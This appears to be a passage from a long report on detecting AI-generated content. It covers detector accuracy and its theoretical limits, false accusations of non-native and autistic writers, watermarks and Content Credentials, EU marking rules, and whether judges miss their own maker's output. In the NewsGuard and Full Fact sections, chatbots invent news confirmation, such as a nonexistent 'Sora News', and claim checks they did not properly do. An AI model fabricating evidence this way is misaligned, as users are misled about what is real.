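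If the judge may wrongly flag up to 1% of human documents, Opus catches 96.1% of all AI prose, including edited documents, and Sol catches 95.3%. DeepSeek needs a stricter cutoff to meet that limit and then catches only 62.0%.

These rates are much better than those of the imaginary judge in the first section. When 2% of items were AI-made, most of that judge's alarms were false, but with Opus's rates on fully AI-written text, about 95% of the alarms would be right.

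One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project credits for its detector. But the main result, that general models match Pangram, doesn't obviously help the company. A more serious concern is that the models may have trained on the public test documents. To check, Desai and colleagues tested them on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction.

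Results on recent news articles are harder to interpret because nobody knows for certain who wrote them. The researchers collected 1,000 articles published after all the models were released, and the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram considered human. Some of the flagged articles may be false alarms, and others may be AI articles that Pangram missed.

Accuracy depends heavily on the model. Karr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and it wrongly flagged 46.7% of abstracts published between 2013 and 2015 as AI-generated. A teacher who uses whichever chatbot is free may get similarly unreliable answers.

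Unlike Pangram, general models also give reasons, which are easier to check than remarks about smooth skin in a portrait. But a stated reason may have had little effect on the verdict. Opus sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it was too early for AI. When the researchers changed all the years in 190 documents to 2026, Opus changed no more than four of its verdicts on either the prose or the ideas, about as many as it changed when given the same request again.

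Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had supplied a text's ideas. A detector that judges only wording can't answer this when, for example, a student writes every sentence from an AI outline, because the prose is human. In a small sample of 50 stories that people had written from a model's ideas, Sol correctly attributed the ideas to AI 72% of the time and Opus 64%.

Some people are also very good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired readers to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles were written by humans or AI. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one article, and most of the automatic detectors tested did worse. The AI articles came from 2024 models, so those readers might find text from current models harder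 to identify.

Ordinary professional experience helps less. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, admissions officers had an AUC of 70%. The study treated GPTZero's classifications as the correct answers, so any GPTZero mistakes would have lowered the officers' score.

### The detection limit and the reply to it

The overlap between human and AI text limits AUC as well as accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

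AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV is again the total variation distance, here between human and machine text. If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68.

TV is the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate H can exceed its false positive rate F by at most TV. The best possible curve therefore follows H = F + TV until H reaches 1 and then stays there, and the formula above gives the area under that curve.

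The proof assumes that the detector judges a single item from one of two fixed sources. It doesn't establish how large the total variation distance (TV) between them is. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV shrinking as models improve, which Sadasivan and colleagues' estimates for models of the time suggested. Watermarking can keep TV high even when the text sounds human, because it deliberately makes a model's word choices statistically different from a person's.

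Since H − F can't be larger than TV, Opus's error rates imply that TV is at least about 0.98 for the fully human and fully AI documents in Desai and colleagues' collection. The ceiling on AUC is then above 99.9%, so it doesn't prevent accurate detection of ordinary chatbot text of this kind. It may limit detection of disguised text, but the failures of Pangram and GPTZero on rewritten abstracts don't prove that it does, because a better detector might still find a difference.

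In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a judge often has more than one sample. If the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of n samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

For example, suppose that 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts have some feature, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. TV is 0.2, and a judge who sees one post can be right at most 60% of the time. A judge who sees 25 independent posts from the same account, and guesses AI if most of them have the feature, is right about 85% of the time. With 100 posts, this rises to about 98%. Halving the difference between the sources would roughly quadruple the number of posts needed for the same accuracy.

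This assumes that all the samples come from the same source, which is reasonable for a suspected bot account or a batch of product reviews. The result helps much less with a single student essay. A longer essay contains more evidence, but its sentences depend on one another, so 50 sentences provide less than 50 separate samples would. The student may also have written some of the sentences and used a chatbot for the rest. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), the result extends to samples that aren't independent. If TV is exactly zero, collecting more samples doesn't help.

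Neither proof depends on the data being text, so both results apply equally to pictures, video and sound. Neighboring frames in a video are nearly identical, so 240 frames provide far less evidence than 240 unrelated pictures.

### Who is wrongly accused

People who write in a second language often write predictably. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays, their false positive rate averaged 61.2%, according to Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays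 as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. But when the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them. The simplified essays also had lower perplexity, which suggests that limited vocabulary was part of the cause.

The best current detectors don't seem to share this fault. In the admissions study of 7,462 applications to an American master's program, researchers found no evidence that GPTZero produced more false positives for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English documents, which should include the 657 essays by English learners in Desai and colleagues' collection. Even if all of Opus's roughly ten false alarms fell on those essays, it would have flagged only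 about 1.5% of them.

Park and colleagues' results show that free detectors remain a risk. They also compared the manuscripts with versions that human editors had corrected. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate by about six points but lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, by at least nine points. The same human corrections can therefore make a writer's text more or less likely to be flagged as AI-written, depending on the detector. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

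A detector may flag one group's writing more often because that group uses AI more. Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, compared with 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues warn that detectors may treat the humanities unfairly. However, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in the four fields tested, so a real difference in AI use seems more likely.

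Autistic writers have also reported false accusations. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap remained when they cut all the posts to 300 words. Forum membership is a rough guide to who is autistic, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-generated. The result is also weak evidence about current commercial detectors.

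In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and the share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. Teachers can accuse students without using a detector, so a more accurate detector would prevent only some of these cases. Even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 of every million essays written without AI.

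## Chatbots that check watermarks, metadata and the web

When a user uploads a file and asks "is this real?", a chatbot with the right tools can check for a watermark, read the file's provenance metadata (a stored record of its origin) or search the web, as well as look at the content itself.

Chatbots often combine these methods in a single answer. When someone uploads a video to the Gemini app, for example, Gemini scans the picture and sound for Google's watermark and, according to Google, also uses "its own reasoning" to reply. If it replies that a clip appears to be AI-generated, that answer may be based on a watermark or only on an impression, which is much weaker evidence.

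### SynthID: a signal inside the picture or sound

SynthID is a watermark that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Software makes tiny changes to the pixels of an image or video, or to the frequencies of a sound, to form a pattern that a matching detector can find but people can't perceive. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot. The software marks a video's pictures and soundtrack separately. PPC Land explains that a check may therefore find a watermark in ten seconds of audio and none in the visuals.

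Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in October 2026. The site reports whether it detected a watermark. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, summarizes the site's guidance that false alarms are possible but very rare, and that the site can find no watermark in an AI-made file because the file's generator doesn't use SynthID or because heavy editing has damaged the signal. Rijo also cites a DeepMind test in which the detector found 99.72% of watermarked images after the most damaging changes tried, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 99.72% figure is for a version of SynthID made for partner companies, and it excludes AI images that never had a watermark.

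A clean result proves little because some AI-made images carry no readable mark. Suppose half of all AI-made pictures carry one, the detector never raises a false alarm, and someone checks 200 pictures, 100 of them AI-made. The detector flags 50, and the 150 it doesn't flag include the other 50 AI-made pictures. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 33%. If 90% of AI-made pictures carried a readable mark, the chance would fall to 9%. The share with a readable mark is probably lower among pictures meant to deceive, since a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add a mark or try to remove the mark afterward. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that internet users have already built tools that they claim remove SynthID.

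Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for Gemini, overstates what a missing watermark shows. It states that a picture without one "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but later acknowledges that many alterations can make the watermark undetectable. Small edits may also leave no detectable watermark, which matters for documents because a forger may change only a date.

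A detected mark is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the picture AI made. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026), the winner of a photo competition lost the prize after someone found a SynthID watermark in the winning picture. The mark alone couldn't show whether the entrant had generated the whole image or used AI to retouch a photograph.

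### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. OpenAI's method, textGrain, makes several altered sets of the model's next-word probabilities, each favoring different words. A secret key determines which set the model uses at each step. The sets average out to the original probabilities.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large". The watermarking software changes the split to 70/30 or 30/70, depending on a key. Someone with the key knows which word the software favored each time, and that word will turn up about 70% of the time in marked text and about 50% in other text. Finding the favored word in seven of ten choices could easily be luck, but finding it in 70 of 100 would be very unlikely to be. Short passages are therefore difficult to check, as are code and exact factual answers, where the model has few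 words to choose from.

OpenAI tested the method on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 69.0% of marked answers in Spanish, the best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in languages where the detector had caught less than 60% of marked answers. Pangram, which looks only at the wording, caught nearly all the fully AI-written documents in Desai and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts, but it suggests that reading a mark isn't always more accurate than judging the content.

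ChatGPT marks its text only in the EU, though developers elsewhere can turn the watermark on. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Neither company has a public page where a teacher could paste an essay to check it. OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector from research and academic institutions, and Anthropic also admits regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational organizations. Anthropic warns that people often use Claude to proofread or translate, so a mark doesn't mean the ideas came from Claude.

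### Content Credentials: a signed history

Content Credentials are the other main kind of mark. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and work like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record into the file, stating what produced it and when.
2. The company behind that product signs the record cryptographically, so that software can later detect tampering.
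3. Each later editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed entry.
4. A checking tool verifies the signatures and shows the history, including who signed it.

The record can be far more informative than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. A screenshot, file conversion or ordinary download can remove it. In a test for The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora kept its credentials when a journalist used the site's download button, but lost them when the journalist right-clicked and chose "Save as". Google Cloud explains that the check also fails if someone edits the file with a program that doesn't follow the standard. A failed check may therefore result from a harmless edit such as cropping.

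OpenAI marks images with both a watermark and metadata because the watermark may survive when the metadata doesn't, while the metadata carries more detail, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

Some cameras also write credentials, so their presence doesn't necessarily mean that AI was involved. Google's Pixel 10 phone adds them to ordinary photographs, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Credentials are therefore the only mark discussed here that can support a verdict of "real". But they don't show that a scene is what it appears to be, since a camera would also sign a photograph of a staged event.

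### Which tools read which marks

The table shows what the main tools could read in late 2026, according to the companies that make them. The sources include Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, OpenAI's Verify page and Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*.

| Tool | What it checks | Marks it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Images, video, audio | Google's own SynthID marks; Content Credentials from many companies |
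| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
| OpenAI Verify | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI's own SynthID marks and Content Credentials |
| Claude's file checker | Supported files, such as PNG and JPEG | Claude's own Content Credentials |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's text detectors | Text, for approved organizations only | Each company's own text watermark |

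The same picture can therefore get different results from different tools. An image from ChatGPT carries both a SynthID mark and Content Credentials. The SynthID Detector should recognize the SynthID mark. Gemini can't, because it reads only Google's SynthID marks, but it should be able to read the credentials. A screenshot of the image lacks the credentials and has no mark that Gemini can read.

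Midjourney, Meta and ElevenLabs also have checkers, each limited to its own company's output, according to Antipov (2026) in *Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя*, a Russian guide to these tools. Antipov notes that Midjourney's mark often disappears when someone re-saves the picture or posts it online.

OpenAI provides a separate Verify page for ChatGPT's users. Using that page is safer than asking the chatbot, because a chatbot can describe a check that it hasn't properly carried out. When the Decoder journalist gave ChatGPT a Sora video that still had its Content Credentials, the chatbot confidently replied that the video had none.

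### What EU law now requires

The EU's marking duty has covered older generators as well as new ones since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rule at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The European Commission says the rules also bind companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

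Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. By 18 November, 103 organizations had signed its section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor Midjourney is on the list, but the law still applies to them. The code of practice doesn't require watermarks in snippets of computer code or in texts shorter than about 150 English words, so many social media posts can go unmarked.

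The EU AI Act requires marks that work across different systems as far as technically feasible. But 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that common standards for marking and detection are still in preparation. Until they exist, someone with a doubtful file may need to try several companies' checkers. Even with common standards, the duty to mark content won't stop users from removing the marks.

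### NewsGuard's test with 20 Sora videos

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested what chatbots do when a visible watermark is missing. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes the test, which NewsGuard published in January. Its analysts used Sora to make 20 videos, each presenting a false claim that had already spread online. Sora put a moving logo on every video, and the analysts used a free tool to make a second copy of each without the logo.

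They uploaded both copies to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked two questions about each, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". That gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. They counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot called the video real, denied that it was AI-generated or declined to judge.

| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
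| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

The chatbots supported some of their wrong answers with invented evidence. One video showed a US immigration agent arresting a six-year-old child. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it, and that it happened at the US–Mexico border. Another video, which still had its Sora logo, contained the claim that Pakistan had sent Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran. Grok mistook the logo for a broadcaster's and described the clip as a report from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

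These answers are worse than a plain mistake because users may take a chatbot's mention of news sources as independent confirmation. The chatbots also seldom disclosed that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't tell whether AI made something.

NewsGuard's test was small. It included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score. It also counted refusals as failures, though "I can't tell" is a sensible answer when a chatbot can't identify AI video. Grok did about as badly as ChatGPT, so the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT is especially bad at detecting Sora videos. All three companies have since released newer models, but the low detection rates are believable because GPT-5.5 missed nearly all the fakes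 in the later test with crisis videos.

Gemini's results show the difference between recognizing a mark and inferring an item's origin from its content. NewsGuard also gave Gemini five images made by Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro, after removing their visible watermarks. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated, probably because the invisible SynthID marks were still there. Five images are too few to give a reliable rate. Gemini failed on most of the Sora videos, where it had no such mark to read, so its success with Google's images gives no reason to trust its verdict on another company's video.

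A mark also remains useful as generators improve, because detecting it doesn't depend on visible mistakes. But a system that infers origin from the content itself can in principle catch output from generators that leave no mark.

### Full Fact's 39 errors

People often ask a chatbot about a post they have just seen, before anyone has checked it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact studied this situation from February 2026 and published its analysis in August. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after the fact check was published.

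In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. In 14 of those 33 cases, at least one model treated a faked, edited or AI-generated picture or video as real. These included a picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane and an image of Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II spacecraft. In another 12, models misidentified what a clip or photograph showed. Grok, for example, identified footage of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv during an Iranian missile attack. An origin detector wouldn't have helped in that case, because the footage was genuine.

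Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it collected, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Both companies that replied objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT app, and that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that the developer interface didn't represent how most people use AI. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested them there.

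OpenAI's point about links matters because people do ask chatbots about them, and a model that receives only a link may never see the picture. In that case, the model should reply that it couldn't examine the picture, and its answer is weak evidence of how well it judges images.

Google's retest is less convincing because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when the fact checks were already online for Gemini to find. It shows that Gemini can repeat a correction, but not that it would have answered correctly before one existed. Google's complaint about old models is partly fair, since two of the three were from an earlier generation. But several of the errors came from the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation.

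Full Fact's second round of questions suggests that chatbots' accuracy depends heavily on web search. After the articles appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about the image of Earth, but two other Gemini models still called it real. Chatbots that search the web are therefore likely to be least reliable in the first hours after an event, before anyone has published a correction.

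### When a real picture is called fake

In one of the 33 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. It repeated this after Full Fact had published its article. The footage was circulating with a false caption, so a warning about the post was justified, but Gemini gave the wrong reason, and anyone who believed it would have thought the fire never happened.

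This kind of error can harm the people in a picture as well as those who see it. People may dismiss a victim's evidence of an attack, and someone filmed doing wrong can cite the chatbot's verdict as a defense. NewsGuard's test couldn't reveal such errors because every video in it was fake.

Reading marks reduces the risk of false alarms but doesn't remove it. SynthID rarely flags an untouched photograph, but a real photograph can acquire a genuine mark if someone edits it with AI. Someone who wanted to discredit a picture could make a minor change with an AI tool and circulate the marked copy. OpenAI warns that its marks don't show whether a model generated the content or edited a user's upload.

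The best defense of a real image or video is usually an earlier or more complete copy. An original file with a camera's Content Credentials would be strong evidence, though few people who share a picture have one. A copy of the market fire footage posted in 2020 would prove it is real, because no AI generator of that time could have made such a realistic video.

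## Whether a judge is blind to generators like itself

When ChatGPT mistakes a fake Sora video for a real one, the reason may be that OpenAI built both systems, so ChatGPT misses the flaws that Sora produces.

The hypothesis is that a judge misses output from its own maker's generator, or from a similarly built one, more often than expected from how hard that output is to detect in general. In the test by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71.2% of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o, also made by OpenAI, and 86.4% of those from Google's Imagen 3. This gap is not enough to show that GPT-5.5 is blind to its own maker's generator, because xAI's Grok 4.3 had a wider gap, catching 60.6% and 87.9%, and people also found the ChatGPT-4o portraits harder.

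A fair test therefore compares two gaps:

extra blindness = (J_other − J_own) − (U_other − U_own)

J is the judge's detection rate, and U is the average rate for unrelated judges. "Own" means output from the judge's maker, and "other" means output from a different company's generator. Suppose a judge detects 60% of its own maker's pictures and 80% of another company's, while unrelated judges detect 65% and 83%. The gap is 20 points for the judge and 18 for the unrelated judges, so the extra blindness is 2 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effects of the judge's overall skill and of how hard each generator's pictures are to detect in general.

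### OpenAI's judges on OpenAI's portraits

The table applies this to judges for which Kim and colleagues report both rates. The last column gives the gap in d′, which measures how well a judge separates AI-made from real items. The real photographs are the same for both generators, so the false positive rate cancels and the gap is z(Imagen 3 rate) − z(ChatGPT-4o rate). Using this gap makes it fairer to compare judges that readily answer "AI" with those that rarely do.

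| Judge | ChatGPT-4o caught | Imagen 3 caught | Gap in points | Gap in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71.2% | 86.4% | 15.2 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 80.3% | 93.9% | 13.6 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.6 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 60.6% | 87.9% | 27.3 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 67.2% | 71.7% | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 97.0% | 95.5% | −1.5 | −0.19 |
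| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral) | 42.4% | 39.4% | −3.0 | −0.08 |
| People | 80.4% | 88.9% | 8.5 | 0.37 |

OpenAI's three models show no consistent extra blindness. Their average gap is 9.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the four unrelated models and 8.5 for people. The result also depends heavily on which model they are compared with. GPT-5.5's extra blindness is 10.7 points against Kimi alone and −12.1 points against Grok alone. Claude Fable 5 isn't a useful comparison, because it caught every portrait from both generators.

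Google made Imagen 3, so its models can be tested for blindness to their own company's generator. All three Google models detected Imagen 3 portraits more often than ChatGPT-4o portraits, as people did. A strong blindness to Google's own generator would have reversed that order.

However, this test could easily miss a moderate effect. With n pictures from each generator and a typical detection rate p, the 95% margin for a comparison between two judges is roughly

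1.96 × √(4p(1 − p) / n)

For 66 portraits and a rate of 70%, the margin of error is 22 points either way, or somewhat less if the judges tend to fail on the same portraits. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,300 pictures from each generator.

### Gemini on Veo, GPT on Sora and Qwen on Wan

Wang and colleagues report signs of "intra-family bias" in how models judge their ASMR videos, but their own figures mostly don't support it. They suggest that Gemini models are unusually poor at catching clips from Google's Veo, and GPT models at catching clips from Sora.

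Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.6% on a mix of real clips and clips from Google's Veo without sound, and 59.1% when the fakes came from Alibaba's Wan2.2, a gap of 7.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 5.8 points. Both Gemini models seem to have some extra trouble detecting Veo clips compared with three GPT models and Zhipu's GLM-4.5V, whose average gap was only 1.5 points, but people had a gap of 5.0, close to Flash's. When the Gemini models also received the sound, the gap shrank to 3.1 points for Pro and 1.0 for Flash.

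The newer Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite result. It did about 20 points better on clips from Veo, which shares its maker, than on clips from Wan2.2 (77.9% against 57.7%). It probably had sound for the Veo clips, but sound had added less than 5 points for the older models. If sharing a maker made a judge blind to a generator's clips, Gemini 3 Pro should not have done so well on Veo.

These figures come from roughly 100 fakes per generator, and some of them conflict. One table implies that Flash flagged 16% of the Veo clips, while another lists 5 out of 100. If the lower figure is right, Flash's gap would be about 12 points, and the evidence that this one model is blind to generators like itself would be stronger.

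Sora shows how a watermark can imitate blindness. GPT-4o caught only 3% of the Sora clips that still had their visible logo, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This looks damning for OpenAI until one adds GPT-5, which flagged 90 of 97 such clips. GPT-4o apparently failed to use the logo. Without it, the differences between Sora and Wan2.2 were tiny for every judge:

| Judge | Sora 2 caught, no logo | Wan2.2 caught | Gap in points |
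|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 7.8% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.7% | 26.2% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 23.5% | −1.5 |

The two GPT models called nearly everything real, which left them little room to do worse on Sora. Still, these results don't suggest that they are especially bad at detecting Sora's output. NewsGuard's test with Sora videos doesn't suggest this either, since Grok failed slightly more often than ChatGPT.

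The crisis videos collected by Liang and colleagues allow a much larger test, with 1,830 clips from each of the generators Wan2.2 and LTX. Alibaba makes both Wan2.2 and one of the judges, Qwen3.7-Plus. That judge's balanced accuracy was 53.7% on Wan2.2 and 64.6% on LTX, a gap of 10.9 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which has no tie to either generator, had a gap of 11.1 points.

GPT-5.5 called almost every clip real, so this comparison uses the judges' ratings instead of their verdicts. Measured by the AUC of those ratings, the gap was 11.5 points for Qwen, 14.7 for Gemini and 10.4 for GPT-5.5. Qwen's extra blindness is therefore about −1 point. Replacing LTX with Runway, Kling, Hailuo or Seedance 2.0 gives values between −6.4 and +1.1. These results are the best evidence against a large effect, but they cover only one company, and Qwen was a poor judge of all these videos.

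### The most direct test

*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) directly tested how well AI judges detect images from generators made by the same company. The test used 50 real photographs of faces and 50 AI faces from each of seven generators. The six judges came from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, which also made six of the generators. The seventh generator, Flux.2 Pro, came from a company that made none of the judges.

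Judges scored about as well on images from their own makers' generators as on images from other companies' generators (p = 0.384, so chance could easily explain the difference). But that test pools strong judges with weak ones and easy generators with hard ones, which could hide a real effect. A better test uses Flux.2 Pro as the comparison generator and calculates from the published scores how much worse, if at all, judges do on their own makers' images.

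| Judges | Their maker's generators | Extra blindness, single images | Extra blindness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 | +10.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.5 and 3 | −2.9 points | −6.9 points |
| Seed 1.6 (ByteDance) | Seedream 4.0 and 4.5 | +3.7 points | +12.3 points |

For single images, OpenAI's judges appear to be worse at detecting images from OpenAI's own generators. This apparent weakness comes from GPT-4o and GPT-5, since GPT-5.2 had a smaller gap than the unrelated judges' average. The weakness disappears in the last column, where each judge saw one real and one AI face and had to pick out the fake. That is the cleaner comparison, because a forced choice removes any general lean towards "real" or "AI". Only ByteDance's result is positive in both columns, and it depends on a single judge and 100 Seedream images.

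Salamon and colleagues also conclude that Gemini can recognise flaws in its own images. They removed the visible logo from a set of Gemini pictures and disrupted the invisible SynthID watermark by passing the pictures through another image generator. Gemini still labelled every picture AI-made. But this part of the study included no real photographs, so a judge that always answered "AI" would have done just as well. The other generator may also have left its own traces in the pictures.

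### Why similarity might hurt

A judge might share an encoder with the generator. An encoder turns a picture into the numbers that a model works with, and it always loses some detail. Suppose a generator composes a picture in those numbers and then garbles the weave of a sweater when it turns them into pixels. If the encoder discards fine weave, the error will be missing from the judge's input, though a different encoder might preserve it.

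However, a judge and a generator from the same company may use different encoders. *SelfThinker* (2026), a paper on models that both read and generate images, explains that Chameleon and Emu3 turn text and images into one kind of token sequence, while Janus and Janus-Pro use separate encoders for reading and generating. If even the two halves of one model can represent images differently, so can a company's chatbot and its video generator. Rival companies could also build on the same public encoder, so a generator could share an encoder with a rival's judge but not with its own company's.

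Wang and colleagues suggest that companies may also cause this blindness by training a generator to satisfy their own judge. For example, suppose 40% of a generator's pictures have bad shadows, which only judge A detects, and 40% independently have bad reflections, which only judge B detects. At first each judge catches 40% of the pictures. If training removes everything that judge A rejects, A catches nothing, while B still catches 40%.

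Some models are trained on their own judgments of their output. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a model generates a picture from a prompt, then either accepts it or describes what to fix. *MODUS* (2026) describes a model that generates several candidates and keeps the one in which it can most confidently locate the requested objects. But both models check whether the picture matches the prompt, and a picture can match a prompt for a red bicycle without looking like a photograph. A judge would be more likely to be blind to AI origin if it rewarded realism. Wang and colleagues offer no evidence that Google or OpenAI trained their video generators this way. If Google had tuned Veo against Gemini 2.5, that might explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better, but so might ordinary progress between models.

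### Why similarity might help

Because of generator shift, trained detectors usually do best on generators included in their training. On *REALIS*, detectors fine-tuned on its training images had an average AUC 15 points higher than detectors used as released, though familiarity with its real photographs may also have helped. A company can produce unlimited labelled examples from its own generator. Including them in a chatbot's training should make the chatbot better at detecting that generator's output, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

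*UniGenDet* (2026) proposes a single framework for both generating images and detecting generated ones, in which each task is meant to improve the other.

Likelihood tests for text also benefit when the judge is similar to the generator, since they work best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. In principle, the same calculation could work for images from a model such as Emu3, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens. But a chatbot asked "is this AI?" normally writes an answer without calculating those probabilities for the file. It may therefore contain information that would identify its own output but be unable to use it in a reply.

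### Models that look at their own pictures

The purest test would use a single model that both generates and interprets images. Researchers have built tests for such models, but they mostly measure other things.

*UniEval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model generate four pictures for each of 1,234 prompts and then answer multiple-choice questions about them. The questions are about content, such as an object or a style, and never about whether the picture is AI-made. An outside model can answer the same questions, which helps to distinguish errors in generating the pictures from errors in interpreting them. Li and colleagues used an outside model as the judge when they compared their scores with people's judgments, so the agreement they found doesn't show that models assess their own pictures well.

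*A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) has a model describe a photograph, generate a new picture from the description, and use that picture to answer the question originally asked about the photograph. This too tests whether the model understands its own picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) checks whether models perform differently on pictures generated by a model from the same maker, but the task is counting, with altered pictures of animals and logos. GPT models had no substantial advantage on pictures made by GPT-4o.

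There is little direct evidence on whether AI judges are worse at recognizing images from their own maker's generators. It consists mainly of one study with 50 faces per generator and a few comparisons from other studies. These results make a large, general blindness unlikely, but they can't exclude an effect of several points or a serious weakness in a particular pair of models. *UniEval* already has much of the design needed to test this. Researchers could add real photographs, ask whether each picture is AI-made, and give the same pictures to several outside judges.

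## Whether a language model can recognise its own text

Researchers have tested self-recognition much more thoroughly with text than with images, but the text results conflict. Models pick out their own writing well above chance in some studies and do no better than guessing in others. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question.

### How the tests differ

A researcher can show a model one text and ask whether the model wrote it, or show it two and ask which one it wrote. Showing two gives the model something to compare and removes any bias towards answering "yes" or "no".

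The text can also appear in different parts of the conversation. A chatbot receives a conversation as one document, with markers that separate the user's turns from its own. The researcher can paste the text into a user's turn, as outside material, or into a turn marked as the model's earlier answer. In the second case, the model has to tell whether someone has replaced its answer.

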